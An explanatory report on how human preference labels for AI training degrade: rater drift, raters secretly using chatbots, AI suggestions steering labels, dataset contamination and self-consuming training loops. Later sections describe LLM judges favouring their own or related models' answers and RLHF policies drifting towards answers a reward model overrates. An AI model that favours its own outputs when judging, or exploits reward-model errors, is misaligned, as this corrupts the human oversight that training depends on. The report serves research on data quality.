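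Park (2011), in *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory*, simulated drifting raters and found that changes in severity barely affected whether test takers ended up in the right category. Changes in how well raters distinguished good work from poor work had a greater effect. A rater's overall severity also mostly cancels out when they choose between two responses, so a developer should worry more about drift in accuracy and in severity specific to one quality.

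### Why a rater's standard moves

Raters' standards may shift because the developer changed the instructions. A deliberate rewrite is not degradation, but labels made under the old rules stay in the dataset, and raters may not all switch on the same day. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025), a framework for scoring AI risks, recommends recording with every score which version of the policy applied. Without that record, a later analyst can't tell whether a rater's scores changed because the rater followed new instructions or because the rater's standards drifted.

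Instructions also leave gaps, which raters fill with their own rules, such as "if in doubt, pick the one with sources". A team leader who repeats such a rule to everyone turns one person's habit into a shared bias. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) warn that raters can agree because they all follow an ambiguous instruction in the same way.

*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) gives a small example of raters agreeing more with each other while their individual scores shifted. Two people rescored a set of texts for subjectivity. Their new scores correlated at 0.678 with each other, higher than either person's correlation with their own earlier scores. Most of these texts were ones on which raters had disagreed the first time, so some convergence was likely anyway. The correlation also doesn't show whether the new common standard was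 better than the old ones.

Raters' standards sometimes change because they have learned something. For *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) had 25 people label manipulation techniques in dialogues. Each labeled 30 texts, then about 175 others over two weeks, then the first 30 again. The total number of labels barely changed, from 1,821 to 1,816, but raters kept only 65% of their original labels on average. They used the vague category "liking" 25% less and the more specific "labeling" 46% more. Models trained on the later labels did slightly better. With 30 examples, DeepSeek-V3.2's overlap with the reference labels rose from 0.521 to 0.536.

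Markiewicz and colleagues interpret this as growing competence, and the raters' more detailed explanations support that interpretation. The model test is weaker evidence, because the reference labels came from the same 25 people during the main phase. The raters had also attended a question session after the first 30 texts, so the later labels may match the reference labels simply because both were produced after that session.

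The order in which raters see answers can also shift their standards. A mediocre answer may look better after ten poor answers than after ten excellent ones. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites older research in which the order of presentation and irrelevant alternatives changed people's choices. If the policy improves steadily, this contrast effect could keep a rater's scores stable and hide the improvement. Pairwise comparison gives some protection because raters see each answer beside the one they are comparing it with.

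The order of answers within a pair seems to be a smaller problem. De Langis and colleagues found no tendency to favour the first or second answer. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then judged some pairs again in reverse order after a substantial delay. Their ratings moved by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. Months of reading AI-written text may also change a rater's taste, and shuffling can't prevent that.

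### When the pool drifts and no rater does

A rater pool's overall standard can shift even if each rater's standard stays fixed. Suppose one group of raters picks the short, correct answer 90% of the time and another group, which values thoroughness, picks it 60% of the time. If the first group supplies two thirds of the labels, the short answer wins 80% of comparisons. If that group's share shrinks to one third, the win rate falls to 70%, and the log-odds fall from 1.39 to 0.85. The win rate depends on each group's share of the labels, so it also falls if nobody leaves but the second group works longer hours and labels more.

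Zhang and Esposito measured such a shift on real ratings. Their interviewing agent belongs to micro1, a company that recruits people for AI training and other remote work, and its reviewers scored 2,611 interviews between March and August 2026. The average score of a batch is

$$\bar{y}_t = \theta_t + \sum_r s_{rt}\,\gamma_r + \text{noise}$$

where θ<sub>t</sub> is the agent's true reliability, s<sub>rt</sub> is reviewer r's share of the batch, and γ<sub>r</sub> is that reviewer's effect on the score. One reviewer worked alone until 21 May. A second then joined and took roughly half of each batch, scoring 0.79 standard deviations lower on the same batches. By 10 August, the newcomer's 43% share had pulled the average down by 0.34. The agent had meanwhile improved by 0.48, so the raw average showed a rise of only 0.13. Over the whole period the raw trend was flat, at 0.002 standard deviations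 a month, against 0.102 after adjusting for who did the scoring.

Zhang and Esposito could make this adjustment because the two reviewers overlapped in nine batches. The first reviewer's scores alone gave a similar trend, 0.124 a month. The gap between the two reviewers' scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 across batches, so a fixed effect per reviewer is only an approximation. More fundamentally, if both reviewers had become stricter together, the data would look the same as if the agent had got worse, so Zhang and Esposito have to assume that the reviewers didn't both become stricter.

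School testing has the same problem between years. Yen, Ochieng and colleagues warn in *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking* that a change of raters can make written-answer questions seem easier or harder, which makes those questions unreliable for linking one year's test to the next.

Rater turnover is rarely random. In Hata's threshold experiment, raters left when they saw their scores fall. If a vendor dismisses people for disagreeing with the majority, the pool will shift towards the majority's habits, good or bad, and agreement among raters will rise.

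### How consistent raters are with themselves

Drift in one rater's standards is detectable only if it stands out from the rater's ordinary inconsistency, which is high in preference work. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared chatbot answers to their own past questions, and ten of them repeated some comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons, with 73.9% agreement where they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, with a margin of error of at least 11 points. Three days is a short time for standards to change, so most of the reversals probably reflect weak preferences. A monitor using repeated comparisons like these would have to distinguish drift from an ordinary reversal rate of about a third.

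The direction of label changes helps to distinguish drift from noise. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) describes two raters who labeled uses of antithesis in research papers, some of them as "annoying". On 80 hidden repeats, the first rater gave the same label 61 times. Three labels changed to "annoying" and four changed from it, as expected from noise. The second rater gave the same label 67 times, but their share of "annoying" labels on papers from 2026 jumped from 5.6% in one batch to 10.0% in the next, which they labeled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. Fatigue would more likely produce a gradual change within a batch, so the jump looks more like a new threshold. The repeats can't confirm this, because only two labels changed to "annoying" and none changed from it.

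Ghafouri and colleagues found cruder inconsistency in PRISM, a public dataset of ratings of chatbot answers. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. That is hard to call drift, since the rater may never have had a standard. The researchers also point out that repeated ratings of the same item cannot reveal that a rater has always misread a criterion in the same way.

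Removing inconsistent raters can change the standard a rater pool applies. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher out of 100. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out the highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A developer who added such a filter halfway through a project would abruptly change the pool's standard, and it is not yet known whether the resulting reward model would be better.

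## Raters who let an AI system answer for them

A filter that removes inconsistent raters may keep people who no longer judge the answers. A rater who gives every pair to the same chatbot could easily contradict themselves less often than one who reads both answers and hesitates. The developer then has a model's preferences stored as human ones, even though the rater isn't tired and their standard hasn't drifted.

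AI can enter a rater's work in three ways. On the lead question, a rater might paste both answers into a chatbot and submit its choice, against the project's rules. The developer might instead build a suggestion into the labeling screen, with the short answer already highlighted for the rater to confirm or change. Or the rater might ask an AI tool only whether boiling removes lead, look at its sources, and then choose. A developer knows about its own suggestions and can measure their effect, but it usually doesn't know when raters use AI secretly. Checking a fact can also easily turn into handing over the choice, because a rater in a hurry can ask the same tool which answer is better.

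### Secret use in 2023

*Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) gives an early estimate of secret AI use. The researchers paid 44 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk a dollar per summary to condense abstracts of medical papers to about 100 words, which ChatGPT can do much faster than a person. They trained a classifier mainly to distinguish 320 ChatGPT summaries from 128 that people had written for a 2019 study, before ChatGPT existed. It was right on 99% of the examples held back from training.

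The classifier gave 21 of the 46 new summaries a probability above 50% of being ChatGPT's, and gave 15 of those a probability of at least 98%. Those two cut-offs produce the published range of 33% to 46%. With so few summaries, the uncertainty is larger than that range, and the 95% intervals together run from 20% to 61%.

Nobody knew which summaries came from ChatGPT, so Veselovsky and colleagues checked the classifier against keystrokes recorded by the task page. Five summaries contained no pasted text, and at the stricter cut-off the classifier classified all five as human-written. Pasting alone is weak evidence of ChatGPT use, since many people pasted phrases from the abstract. But 13 of the summaries with pasted text had little wording in common with the abstract, and the classifier attributed ten of those to ChatGPT, as one would expect if the text had been pasted from a chatbot.

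A few weeks later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues repeated the task on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research, and again estimated that about a third of participants used AI (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). To test ways of preventing this, they randomly assigned 720 people to nine versions of the task. The table gives the classifier's estimate of AI use in each version.

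| Instruction | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| "In your own words" | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Explicit request not to use AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

An explicit request combined with either obstacle cut AI use by nearly half. The request alone did much less, and asking people to use their own words had no statistically significant effect.

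Measures to prevent AI use also made the remaining use harder to find. According to the journal version, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, people who admitted using AI finished about 22% faster than the rest, but the difference was no longer statistically significant in the versions with an obstacle to AI use. Disabling paste also removes pasting as a clue. Asking people afterwards doesn't make up for these lost clues, because only 11 of the 31 people who had either finished implausibly fast or pasted in telltale text from ChatGPT's web page admitted using AI.

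These percentages don't measure the share of preference labels that come from AI. AI saves most of the minutes it takes to write a summary, but it saves less time on a choice between two short answers, which takes only seconds. A rater with 15 minutes to fact-check two long technical answers still has plenty of reason to ask for help. A rater who consults a chatbot copies text out of the task and then clicks a button, so a text classifier has nothing to examine, and finding copied choices requires statistical tests on the labels.

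### What surveys add

Later surveys suggest that AI use remained common. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used AI for open-ended questions. In the paper's own survey, which ran from August 2025 to March 2026, 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers online had noticed AI use.

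That figure is hard to interpret because the other 56 may have prevented AI use or may have missed it. Researchers with more than five years' experience noticed AI use more often (60%), which makes it more likely that the others missed it. People who already worried about the problem were probably also more likely to volunteer. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

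Among the 44, the most common clues were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion, each mentioned by 64%. Only five people had used automated detectors. Most people excluded responses they suspected were AI-generated, but 14% kept them in the data with no special treatment.

Christoforou, Demartini and Otterbacher (2024), in *Generative AI in Crowdwork for Web and Social Media Research*, surveyed workers on three platforms at two points in time and found no change in self-reported AI use. Workers on Mechanical Turk reported using AI much more often than those on Prolific or Clickworker. A developer that switches vendors could therefore suddenly raise its share of AI-made labels, even if no rater changes habits. Self-reports probably understate AI use, since few of the people caught using it in the Prolific experiment admitted it.

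### Dismissals among people who train commercial models

People who train commercial models provide more direct evidence, but no measured rate. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects and saw internal documents. Two said that people had lost the work for using AI. One said it happens "all the time", and that in a group of thousands "there are tons that have been caught". Another contractor admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Two of the three had worked through Mercor, which told Cox that its contracts prohibit AI use and that it removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

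Reviewers reportedly identify AI use by looking for repeated words, punctuation typical of AI (such as many em dashes), and work that arrives very quickly. One document forbids them to use GPTZero or any other AI detector, on the grounds that such tools are unreliable. It tells them to judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue, and not to reveal what raised their suspicion, because people could then hide it. Reviewers also post examples in chat channels and ask colleagues whether the work looks AI-generated, and one contractor said the answer is usually yes.

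This review probably catches careless users. It cannot show how many raters use AI, because nobody finds out whether the raters who pass used it, and reviewers may also flag a person who naturally writes like an AI system. The ban on detectors seems sensible, since GPTZero recognised six of ten ChatGPT summaries when Veselovsky and colleagues tested it in 2023.

The evidence available to reviewers also depends on what raters write. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes a project in which OpenAI's contractors read a real user's prompt, summarise what the user wants, then rate and critique several answers. Reviewers can find signs of AI use in the summary and critique, but not in the rating. A rater who chooses honestly but has a chatbot write the critique can therefore be dismissed even though the label is sound. Developers should worry more about a rater who copies a chatbot's choice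 and types a plausible reason by hand, because nothing in the text would show that the choice was copied.

Cox's first article also quotes a contractor on other companies' projects who admits to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. Searching for AI-style prose would not find this person either.

Scale AI, a large data-labeling company, reportedly had a cruder version of the problem when it worked for Google. In *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, Landymore summarises an investigation by the magazine Inc., which obtained internal documents about "Bulba Experts", a program meant to employ specialists to train Google's AI. According to the documents, people flooded the program between March 2023 and April 2024 with what the company called spam, including gibberish, false information and "GPT-generated thought processes". Former contractors said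 that many of the spammers still got paid, and that some who were caught came back by disguising their location. Supervisors were advised to check entries with ZeroGPT, an AI detector.

Scale AI called the story inaccurate and said it had clear safeguards "to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". Both accounts could be partly true. The documents are evidence that people submitted AI-written material, but they don't establish how much of it reached Google's training data.

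### Suggestions built into the task

When an AI suggestion is part of the task, researchers can compare raters who see it with raters who don't. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) made this comparison in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, with 410 raters and more than 7,000 annotations. Most raters read excerpts from community conversations in New York about health and vaccination, and marked which of 20 themes applied, such as mistrust or family influence. The task is subjective, and agreement among raters working alone was low to moderate.

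Five people labeled each of 200 excerpts without help. Other groups of five saw themes suggested by GPT-4, shown either as a line of tags under the text, as the same line with a note that the tags came from AI, or as themes already highlighted in the form.

| Result on the New York excerpts | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66 to 79 seconds |
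| Suggested themes that at least three of five raters chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| Suggested themes that all five raters chose | 8% | 28% to 38% |

Raters who saw AI suggestions took longer than those who didn't, possibly because they also had to answer an extra question about the suggestions' quality. They felt more confident and believed they understood the task better, but they failed the test questions about as often as raters without help. Telling raters that the suggestions came from AI made little difference to how they used them.

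The accepted suggestions changed the dataset. By majority vote, the raters identified "basing decisions on data" as a reason for a vaccination decision in four excerpts without help and in 19 with GPT-4's tags on the screen.

The suggestions also made GPT-4 appear more accurate. Schroeder and colleagues scored its labels with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrongly added labels. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the majority labels of unaided raters and 0.79 against those of raters who had seen its text suggestions, although its labels were identical in both comparisons. The score of Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model, likewise rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when raters saw Llama's suggestions.

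This is a serious problem for anyone who uses agreement or held-out accuracy to monitor a feedback channel. If a developer starts highlighting the answer that its reward model prefers, raters will agree more with one another and with the reward model, and they will report greater confidence. All of these measures will improve even though the labels have become less independent.

Drawing suggestions from several models might not solve the problem. GPT-4 and Llama matched each other with an F1 of 0.62, closer than either came to the unaided raters. Different models can evidently apply a category in a similar way that differs from how people apply it. Raters who secretly consult different chatbots may therefore still lean the same way.

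The experiment doesn't show that the new labels were wrong, because there was no correct answer to compare them with, only the majority view of people who often disagreed. Schroeder and colleagues also note that experts, or people with ties to the communities in the recordings, might defer less to the AI.

### How people handle a wrong suggestion

On questions with a correct answer, researchers can check whether people follow an AI only when it is right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment in which people saw a model's two leading answers to 122 low-confidence questions. Participants adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell the difference, but not much. This help raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and had no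 statistically significant effect where it was wrong.

Raters' attitudes toward AI also matter, even on dry tasks. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people corrected labels that an AI had filled in on tables of emissions data. Those who liked AI less left fewer of its errors uncorrected and were more accurate overall. The AI's accuracy on the first three screens had no detectable effect on how people treated the next seven, so seeing early mistakes did not appear to make them more careful.

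Changing what raters see on the screen may be easier than changing who the raters are. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several kinds of help for people judging whether sentences were factually correct, in cases where the AI was unsure. When people saw the AI's full output, they relied on it too much. When they saw only the evidence it had gathered, they did better than unaided people where the AI's verdict was right, and no differently where it was wrong. Showing two opposing AI arguments also avoided the over-reliance, but it didn't help where the AI was right. For the lead question, these results favour showing a rater a passage from a health agency over a highlighted answer.

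### People with AI tools against people alone

Some developers encourage raters to use AI as a tool. The best public case for doing so is *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which describes a family of openly available reward models. Fewer than 20 trained raters judged preference pairs under a detailed protocol. They could consult chatbots and search engines but were not allowed to leave the whole decision to a model. They had to check facts with a search engine, and for code they had a chatbot run the program.

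Liu and colleagues compared labeling methods by having the same pairs relabeled with each one and counting how many new labels matched the protocol's reference labels.

| Who labeled the pairs | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI and people together | 87% | 77% |
| AI and people, with the AI shown similar human-labeled pairs | 93% | 84% |

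Combining people with AI beat people alone by six points on objective pairs, but by only one point on subjective pairs in the simpler version. AI alone did worst on both. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably do better, at least on the objective pairs.

This comparison has a major weakness because the reference labels came from raters who could use AI themselves. For many objective pairs, a model had already graded each answer before the rater read it. A method that uses AI will tend to match labels made with AI, whether or not those labels are correct. This is the same inflation that Schroeder and colleagues measured, and the table can't show how much of the six points it accounts for.

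Liu and colleagues ran another test that depends less on those labels. They had the same raters label three comparable subsets of data under different conditions, then trained a reward model on each set of labels. The starting average on public benchmarks was 71.0. Labels from raters who saw only the conversation and two answers raised it to 71.4. The average reached 72.1 when raters had AI-written notes on what a good answer to each prompt needed, and 74.2 when they had the full set of tools.

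The three subsets differed by up to 0.6 points before relabeling, so the gain of 0.4 could come from those existing differences. The gain of 3.2 is much harder to explain that way. In a separate comparison, filtering the data with AI alone added 0.1 points, while human filtering added 2.3. AI helped much more when a person used it to check things than when it replaced the person.

These benchmarks favour the tasks where checking helps most. Several test whether a reward model can recognise a correct solution in mathematics, code or science, and at least one includes preferences based on GPT-4's ratings. They provide good evidence that people with AI tools produce better labels on such tasks, but much weaker evidence about whether the labels preserve what people prefer on questions of taste.

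### How accuracy can rise while diversity falls

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Information seeking and coding made up 73% of Skywork's prompts, so most of its data involved things that someone can look up or run. A rater who doesn't know the programming language can only guess, and no useful information is lost when a test result replaces that guess. Schroeder's raters, however, were interpreting what someone meant. Their differences partly reflected how people understand one another, and GPT-4's suggestions replaced some of that variation with the model's interpretation.

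A higher accuracy score can also conceal the loss. Suppose careful people split 60 to 40 over which letter is kinder in each of many pairs of condolence letters. A developer who treats the majority's choice as correct will count 60% of their labels as correct. If every rater instead follows an AI that picks the majority's letter in three out of four pairs, measured accuracy rises to 75%. But the labels no longer show the disagreement on any pair, and on a quarter of the pairs they all favour the letter that most people would have rejected.

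The reward model learns from the proportion of comparisons each response wins, so its scores are distorted even when the AI agrees with the majority. If half the raters follow the AI and the others judge for themselves, the preferred letter wins 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 80% of comparisons instead of 60%, and the score gap grows from 0.41 to 1.39. That is as large as the gap between the two lead answers, even though one of those answers is false and nothing is wrong with the losing letter.

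If the AI prefers the other letter, fewer raters are enough to do damage. When 30% of them secretly submit its choice, the majority's letter wins only 0.70 × 0.60 = 42% of comparisons, and the reward model learns to prefer the letter that most people like less. The same 30% might improve the labels on the lead question, because a current chatbot is likely to judge correctly that boiling doesn't remove lead. A developer knows the mix of prompts but not how many raters secretly use AI, and the harm depends heavily on both.

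The summaries from Prolific show the same trade-off in real data. Those the classifier attributed to AI kept 40% of the abstracts' essential keywords, compared with 31% for those it attributed to people. They were also much more alike, scoring 46% on a measure of similarity, compared with 27%. The AI summaries were better by the usual measure of quality, but a researcher studying how people summarise would have had to discard them. Asking people not to use AI also led them to keep fewer keywords.

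Liu and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their protocol. It gives raters a guideline for each pair to make them consistent, so it may miss minority preferences. A developer can use AI tools on factual prompts and withhold their suggestions on matters of taste. It can also have raters judge a random share of all pairs without AI help, as Schroeder and colleagues did with their control group. Without that share, the developer can't tell whether raters have come to agree with the model or are just accepting its suggestions.

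## Model-made material in preference data

A developer who has people judge some pairs without AI help needs to be able to identify those labels months later. If the file no longer shows which labels they are, the developer can't compare them with the AI-assisted ones, and the data is contaminated.

Preference data contains a lot of model-written text by design. The policy wrote both answers to the lead question, as intended. Contamination begins when someone treats a model's work as evidence of what a person asked, knew or preferred. A model may have written the prompt, the reference answer that reviewers use to check raters, or the critique that accompanies a choice, or it may have made the choice itself.

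### How it gets in and which records would reveal it

| Model-made item | How it gets in | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A vendor short of real user questions generates more | Source of each prompt, with the model's name and version |
| Reference answer | An expert drafts it with a chatbot | Author, tools used and earlier drafts |
| Critique | A rater chooses, then pastes in an explanation | Log of pasted text, kept separately from the choice |
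| Label | A rater copies a chatbot, or the developer's software fills in skipped pairs | Who or what made the first choice, and every later change |
| Mixed dataset | Someone merges human and AI labels and drops the source column | A source field for each label that survives merging |

Model-made prompts probably do the least harm. The rater still compares two answers honestly, although the questions may differ from what people ask. A bad reference answer can do much more damage. If a chatbot drafts a reference answer that recommends boiling water to remove lead, and nobody corrects it, reviewers will mark down the raters who chose the right answer. A vendor that dismisses low scorers will then lose its better raters.

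Raters' written critiques matter when a developer trains a model on the reasons for their choices as well as the choices. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that AI editing significantly changes the meaning of what people write, so a rater who only wants a critique polished may submit a different criticism from the one they wrote. It also cites data from ICLR, a large AI conference, as evidence that people pass off AI text as their own in professional settings.

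Someone has to know where data came from to record it accurately. A source field can show that a developer or an honest vendor mixed model-made data with human data, but if a rater secretly copied a choice from a model, the record will still show the rater's name and the word "human".

It also helps to record which model wrote each answer. For AI-judged evaluations, *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends recording which model versions the systems and evaluators use, then counting how often an evaluator favours systems built on the same model as itself. Without such records, nobody can check preference labels for the same favouritism.

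### What a hidden share does over several rounds

A small calculation shows how undisclosed AI labels can build up. The numbers are an illustration, not measurements. Let h be the score gap that human choices imply between two answers, and let m<sub>t</sub> be the gap that the model has learned after round t. A share s of the labels comes from a judge that copies the current model's taste and adds a constant bias b. This could happen if raters consult the developer's latest chatbot, which learned from last month's labels and also has a fondness for long answers. The next round then learns

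$$m_{t+1} = (1-s)\,h + s\,(m_t + b)$$

The process settles where m<sub>t+1</sub> equals m<sub>t</sub>, which gives

$$m^* = h + \frac{sb}{1-s}$$

With b = 0.5 and a model that starts at the human value, the error grows as follows.

| Share of copied labels | Error after round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | Lasting error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

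Doubling the share makes the lasting error 3.5 times as large. It also makes an early check less informative, because the first round then shows only 40% of that error, down from 70%.

Careful people split 60 to 40 over the condolence letters, a score gap of 0.41. If the judge leans towards the less popular letter, a share of 0.3 eventually narrows the learned preference to about 55 to 45, and a share of 0.6 reverses it to about 41 to 59.

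The calculation assumes that human taste, the share and the bias stay constant, that each round's labels replace the previous ones, and that the model learns the average exactly. The percentages are approximate because the calculation averages score gaps, whereas a real dataset pools choices. Keeping purely human labels from earlier rounds would lower the effective share.

If the judge copies the model without adding a bias, the error shrinks each round as long as some labels still come from people. When s, the judge's share of the labels, is 0.3, an error of 0.5 falls to 0.15 after one round and 0.045 after two. Copying alone therefore only delays the return to human taste. Biases that change direction between rounds also tend to cancel out. If the judge is instead a fixed outside model whose taste differs from people's by 0.5, the error stays at 0.15 when s is 0.3 and at 0.30 when s is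 0.6. But if all the labels come from the copying judge, there are no human labels to correct the model, and the error grows by the judge's bias, b, every round.

### Judges that favour related models

The possible size of b depends partly on whether AI judges favour text that resembles their own. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge favours a model trained on the judge's own answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of a smaller model, Mistral 7B, on each set of answers. The three large models then judged these "students" against one another on 1,305 test questions.

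The preference leakage score measures how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' rates for that student, as a percentage of that average. If GPT-4o gives its student a 62% win rate and Gemini gives the same student 38%, the average is 50% and the score is 24%. Both judges see the same answers, so a better student doesn't by itself produce a high score. The score can't be used to tell which judge is wrong, because no person judged the answers.

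For the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, the score depended strongly on how the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers.

| Relationship between the judge and the writer of the training answers | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| Same family but an older series, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o | 2.8% |

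The effect isn't universal. GPT-4o and Llama showed almost none when each judged its own student against the other's, with an average score of −0.1%.

Those students had learned to imitate whole answers. In a test closer to contaminated preference data, the large models only chose between answers, the students were trained on those choices, and the score fell to 5.2%. This is one comparison with one pair of large models, but it suggests that training on a judge's choices passes on much less of what the judge favors than training on its full answers. In the main experiment, where students imitated answers, mixing in data written by humans or other models reduced the leakage. The leakage rose with the related model's share of the data, and Li and colleagues found no clear threshold below which the share was safe.

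The judges seemed unable to recognise their own students' answers. When asked whether an answer came from its student, each judge was right only 41% to 53% of the time. A small classifier trained to identify which of the three students had written an answer was 82.4% accurate, so the answers did have a recognisable style. In a follow-up, rewriting the answers to remove that style cut the GPT–Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was lowest on mathematical questions and higher on subjective ones such as writing tasks, so the letters are more exposed to it than the lead question.

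*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with known answers and found that, when judging, strong models often preferred their own answers because those answers were better. Harmful favouritism, where a model chooses its own wrong answer, persisted particularly when the model was bad at the task.

But a judge that can't solve a problem may choose wrong answers whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by replacing the judge's bad answer with an equally bad one from another model. Only about half of the earlier findings stayed statistically significant. On a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 33.5%, but this doesn't show favouritism, because it gave other models' wrong answers 7.6 points more. Gemma 2 9B still favoured its own inferior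 answers by 22.9 points on a set of open-ended questions.

The two papers also differ on whether long reasoning before the verdict reduces harmful self-preference. The 2025 paper reports that it does, whereas Roytburg and colleagues found limited evidence of this once they applied their control. Whether a judge is guessing or favouring its own style matters less for a developer with hidden AI labels than for a benchmark. Guessing adds random error and self-preference adds shared bias, but neither provides the human judgment that the dataset is supposed to contain.

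### Training loops that feed on their own output

Researchers have also studied what happens when a model trains on its own outputs after people have picked the best ones. In an early result, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proved that repeated retraining of this kind maximises the expected reward under the preferences used for picking. This is encouraging, but it also implies that the retraining will optimise for biased preferences just as effectively.

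In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) also let the simulated users' taste change. Their image model drew ten kinds of object, such as airplanes, cats and ships. In each round it produced 10,000 images, a formula representing the users selected 5,000, and the model trained on those. The users initially liked airplanes, and their taste then moved 1% of the way towards the model's average output each round. With no fresh data, airplanes rose from about 10% of the images to over 95% in 20 rounds. When the users initially liked cats, cats became dominant instead. When real photographs made up 90% of the training data, all ten kinds stayed near equal shares from either starting point.

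One kind of image still took over when the simulated taste changed at different speeds, so repeated selection was enough to cause the collapse without much help from changing taste. The experiment is an extreme case, because its users began with a strong preference for one kind of object.

The choice of fresh data mattered as well as the amount. When half the training data was real and spread evenly across the ten kinds, the four kinds the researchers wanted to protect each ended up with 5.9% to 7.7% of the images. A mix with only a third real data, chosen to favour those four, kept each of them above 8%. For preference data, this suggests adding human labels where the AI judge is most likely to be biased, such as on matters of taste, instead of spreading them evenly.

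A training loop can also fail when the labels are accurate. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, studied the usual setup, in which the reward model is retrained on answers the policy writes. A standard policy update treats the reward model as fixed and ignores how the policy's current answers will affect later scores. The policy can then concentrate on answers that the reward model overrates, and retraining on a narrow set of such answers can reinforce the error. In a simulation with a known best answer, standard training first moved the policy towards that answer and then away from it. This was particularly likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true preferences.

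They then trained Llama 3.2 1B for 500 rounds, using a frozen copy of the same model to supply the "human" labels, and tested a correction for the policy's influence on the reward model. When calculated from the frozen model's own preferences, the correction beat standard training on 440 of 817 test questions, lost on 256 and tied on the rest. A more practical version, calculated without those preferences, won on 242 and lost on 201. Another AI model judged the results, so this small proof of concept contains no evidence about human raters.

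Models also train on one another's outputs. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) proves that two such models reach a stable state if each round contains enough real data. It also constructs a case in which adding human-selected data to one model's training makes that model less aligned with its users. The data improves alignment at first, but the second model changes in response, and training on its outputs more than reverses the improvement. This reversal requires strong coupling between the models, and nobody knows how strongly commercial models are coupled through shared training data.

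### Whether exposure to AI changes what people prefer

All the reassuring results above depend on a fixed reference outside the loop. In preference data that reference is human taste, which may shift because raters spend their working days reading AI answers.

Some experiments do find that people absorb an AI's bias. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed people 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the group looked more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but an AI trained on 5,000 slightly biased human answers called 65% of the groups sad. New participants judged each group before seeing the AI's answer, so they couldn't just copy it. They still learned its bias, and their rate of "sad" answers rose from 49.9% beforehand to 56.3% across 300 trials with the AI, reaching 61.4% in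 the last block.

People who instead saw other people's answers showed no significant change. In a task about moving dots, an accurate AI reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points.

The experiment also shows that random error in labels can lead an AI to amplify a shared bias. When the training labels were accurate apart from a 3-point lean towards "sad", the AI reproduced that lean. When the labels were random with the same lean, it called every group sad, because the lean was the only pattern left to learn. A reward model trained on careless labels might similarly exaggerate a small habit that raters share.

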